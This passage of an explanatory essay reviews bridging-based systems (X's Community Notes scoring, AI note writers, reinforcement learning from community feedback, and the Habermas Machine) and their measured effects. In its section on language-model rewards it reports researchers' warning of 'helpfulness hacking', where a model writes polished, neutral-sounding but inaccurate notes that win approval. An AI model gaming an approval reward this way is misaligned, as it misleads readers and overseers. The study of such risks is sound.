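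The 2022 version also filtered its contributors. After fitting the model once, it dropped people whose early ratings matched the provisional outcomes less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had done badly. This removed about half of the contributors and half of the ratings before the final scoring. Although the system was built to account for disagreement between sides, it chose whose ratings to count partly by how well they agreed with the provisional outcomes.

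### What notes do once they appear

Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with a simple vote by showing Twitter users misleading posts with or without a note. Notes chosen by the bridging algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with a post's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen because at least 84% of their ratings were "helpful". Bridging notes also seemed helpful to about 3 percentage points more Democrats and 10 points more Republicans than notes chosen by other methods did.

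The 41% figure probably overstates the algorithm's effect, because it comes from the same survey the researchers used to choose the algorithm. That survey covered only 38 notes, and the methods picked notes on different posts, some of which may have been easier to correct. The reduction in the next survey was 26%. In a randomised test on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

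Later studies of the public system also found large effects. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one that measured a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and another that put the average reduction in spread at 62%. These studies measure the effect of having a note, so they don't show how much choosing notes by bridging helps. Notes also often miss the early stage when a post spreads fastest, according to a study of 237,180 chains of posts and reposts quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

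### Notes that nobody outside the scheme sees

More than 90% of proposed notes never reach the public, according to a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) that Fortune (2025) reported. The publication rate for English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the rate for Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. The news site Indicator, which counted notes differently, reported that the publication rate fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

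Some of these notes failed because too few people rated them. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for publication. But among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict, about 80% still had no verdict, while 10.4% were publicly visible and 9.0% had been judged not helpful. Contributors may have split by viewpoint on the notes without a verdict or found them mediocre, and the totals don't show which.

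Wojcik and colleagues foresaw that their algorithm could, in an extreme case, become good at choosing notes on trivial subjects and fail on the most divisive ones, because it needs at least a few people on each side to agree. They had seen it select good notes on contentious political and health topics, but only in a small US pilot.

### Cross-viewpoint agreement as a reward for language models

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that language models should write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. The ratings would also train the models, in a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback:

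1. A reward model predicts how various types of contributor would rate a draft note.
2. The system combines the predicted ratings into an expected quality score, iₙ.
3. The language model learns to write notes with high expected scores.

With the 80 and 20 annotators above, rewarding pooled approval would teach the model to write notes like X, while rewarding agreement between the two groups would teach it to write notes like Y.

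Li and colleagues also describe how the method could go wrong. A model might learn "helpfulness hacking", writing polished, neutral-sounding notes that persuade both sides but are inaccurate. It might also settle on one bland, inoffensive style, a familiar objection to the Borda count. They suggest rewarding novelty as well as predicted approval, and giving contributors AI tools that argue for and against a note before they rate it.

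Since September 2025, X has let developers run AI writers that submit notes, though people still do all the rating. A developer's daily quota depends on a hit rate. To calculate this, X subtracts the number of notes judged not helpful from the number shown, then divides by the number with enough ratings or a verdict. In general, a hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500. Developers therefore benefit from agreement across viewpoints even if they never train a model on it.

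The largest AI writer, Community Writer, belongs to the company. One of its writing models is a version of Grok, the company's language model, trained further on Community Notes data. Another customised model predicts whether contributors will find a draft helpful and blocks weak ones. Once contributors start rating a proposed note, a simpler model tracks the early ratings, grouped by the contributors' viewpoints, and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to be shown publicly, sometimes after three or four ratings. Miller and colleagues say only that the writing model was trained using what people previously found helpful, so its reward may not exactly match the one in the 2025 proposal.

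In June 2026, Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Indicator found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. The total number of human and AI notes shown per day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes X's test of a version in which AI drafts a note on request and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions.

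The company's evaluation measures approval, views and speed, but not accuracy. Community Writer is efficient partly because it skips posts that one of its models predicts won't end up with a helpful note from anyone. In the broadest feed of candidate posts, this filter removed 83% of them, including about a quarter of those on which a human-written note succeeded. Posts can fail the filter because few people will see them or because contributors are unlikely to agree, so maximising bridging approval gives a writer an incentive to avoid divisive subjects.

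In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on the platform for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown publicly | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Judged not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average quality score, all ratings | 0.25 | 0.24 |
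| Average quality score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The AI notes were published less often, but they also tended to arrive later, because AI writers must wait for enough users to flag a post. The regularisation penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored significantly higher, but the number that would qualify for publication did not differ significantly.

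On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning contributors rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning contributors rated them only about 0.01 higher. Contributors who gave a note less than full approval were more likely to call it unnecessary if an AI wrote it (36.6% versus 25.7% for human notes), often because the note had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

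Li and Bakker's note writer was a language model that followed written instructions. It had no special training on the ratings, although a filter trained on Community Notes data checked its drafts. The experiment shows that a language model can write notes that people with different viewpoints accept, but it doesn't test whether training on bridging scores makes a model better at writing such notes, or more honest.

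### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for agreement on political opinions rather than on corrections. It combines a language model that drafts statements with a reward model that predicts people's approval, as did a forerunner that Bakker and colleagues built in 2022. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, mostly in groups of about five.

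For each question, the process runs as follows:

1. Every member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. Members rank a set of statements themselves and write critiques of the winner, which the system uses to draft revised statements in the same way.

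Unlike Community Notes, the voting rule weights every member equally and gives no extra credit for approval from opposing sides. Any protection for dissenters has to come from the drafts and critiques.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

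Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Discussion through the machine raised agreement by about eight points on average, roughly the same as moving that split to 84% to 16%. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of experiments. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. But opinions converged about as much in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from the AI in particular.

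The team repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and found a similar increase in agreement. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

Critics have mostly questioned consensus as a goal, and none of the objections below disputes the measured increase in agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't treat consensus as the goal towards which discussion should be steered. It also reports Palomo Hernández's objection that the training data, the target and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. A post in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic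 life.

### Shared values or wording that nobody minds

People can approve the same text without sharing values. In the Birdwatch surveys, notes made people less likely to agree with a post's claim but had no clear effect on whether they called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted the correction but still felt that the post expressed a larger truth. If so, the notes produced agreement about a fact without changing the values behind the dispute.

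Wording matters too. Several contributors often write notes on the same issue, and Wojcik and colleagues consider it a strength that the algorithm can choose the least polarising of several equally good notes. This seems a sensible use of bridging for factual corrections, since neutral phrasing may help readers accept information they would otherwise reject. It is less useful for learning values, because a model can win approval by changing its tone without resolving the disagreement.

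The Habermas Machine's results are harder to interpret. After 66.6% of discussions, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They also reported no change in their view 60.3% of the time, so both must have been true in at least a quarter of cases. In those cases, the statement may have better expressed what participants already thought, or it may have been general enough to fit several positions.

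In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), members of the team define the common ground that the machine finds modestly, as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. By that definition, a statement reporting that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another is a success. It would also be a more informative training signal than a vague sentence that everyone can endorse.

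One way to separate shared values from agreeable wording would be to ask people what a statement implies for a specific case. If everyone endorses "immigration should be fair and well managed" but only half would admit a particular applicant, they agree on the wording but not on the policy. Neither approving a note nor ranking group statements includes this step.

### When the minority is right

Suppose the 20 annotators who support note Z are correct and the other 80 are mistaken. Bridging gives note Z a quality of 0.50, much better than the 0.20 it would get from raw approval. But note X, which only the mistaken majority supports, also gets 0.50, and both score below note Y. Under bridging, a minority can block a false note more easily than it can publish a true one.

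Even a group's power to block a note depends on whether its members differ from other raters along the main political divide, because the 2022 model gave each person a single viewpoint number. If 90% of each side approve of a note about a medicine, and the 10% who object on each side are pharmacists who have noticed an error, the note still scores 0.90 because the pharmacists are spread across both sides. If they often disagree with the final outcome, the filter on contributors may also remove them.

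Miller and colleagues cite research in which 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That figure does not measure how many accurate notes stayed hidden. Renée DiResta, who built an AI writer to correct rumours about the 2026 US midterm elections, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that accuracy and neutral wording do not guarantee that a note will be published.

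The Habermas Machine lets dissenters explain their views, which a rating doesn't. On average, 29% of a group held the minority position, and the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Participants still moved towards the majority position more often than towards the minority one. The machine also cannot check facts, and the trial with 200 people left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. A minority with better evidence had to make its case in a short written critique, and the other participants saw that critique only as the machine had worked it into the revised statement.
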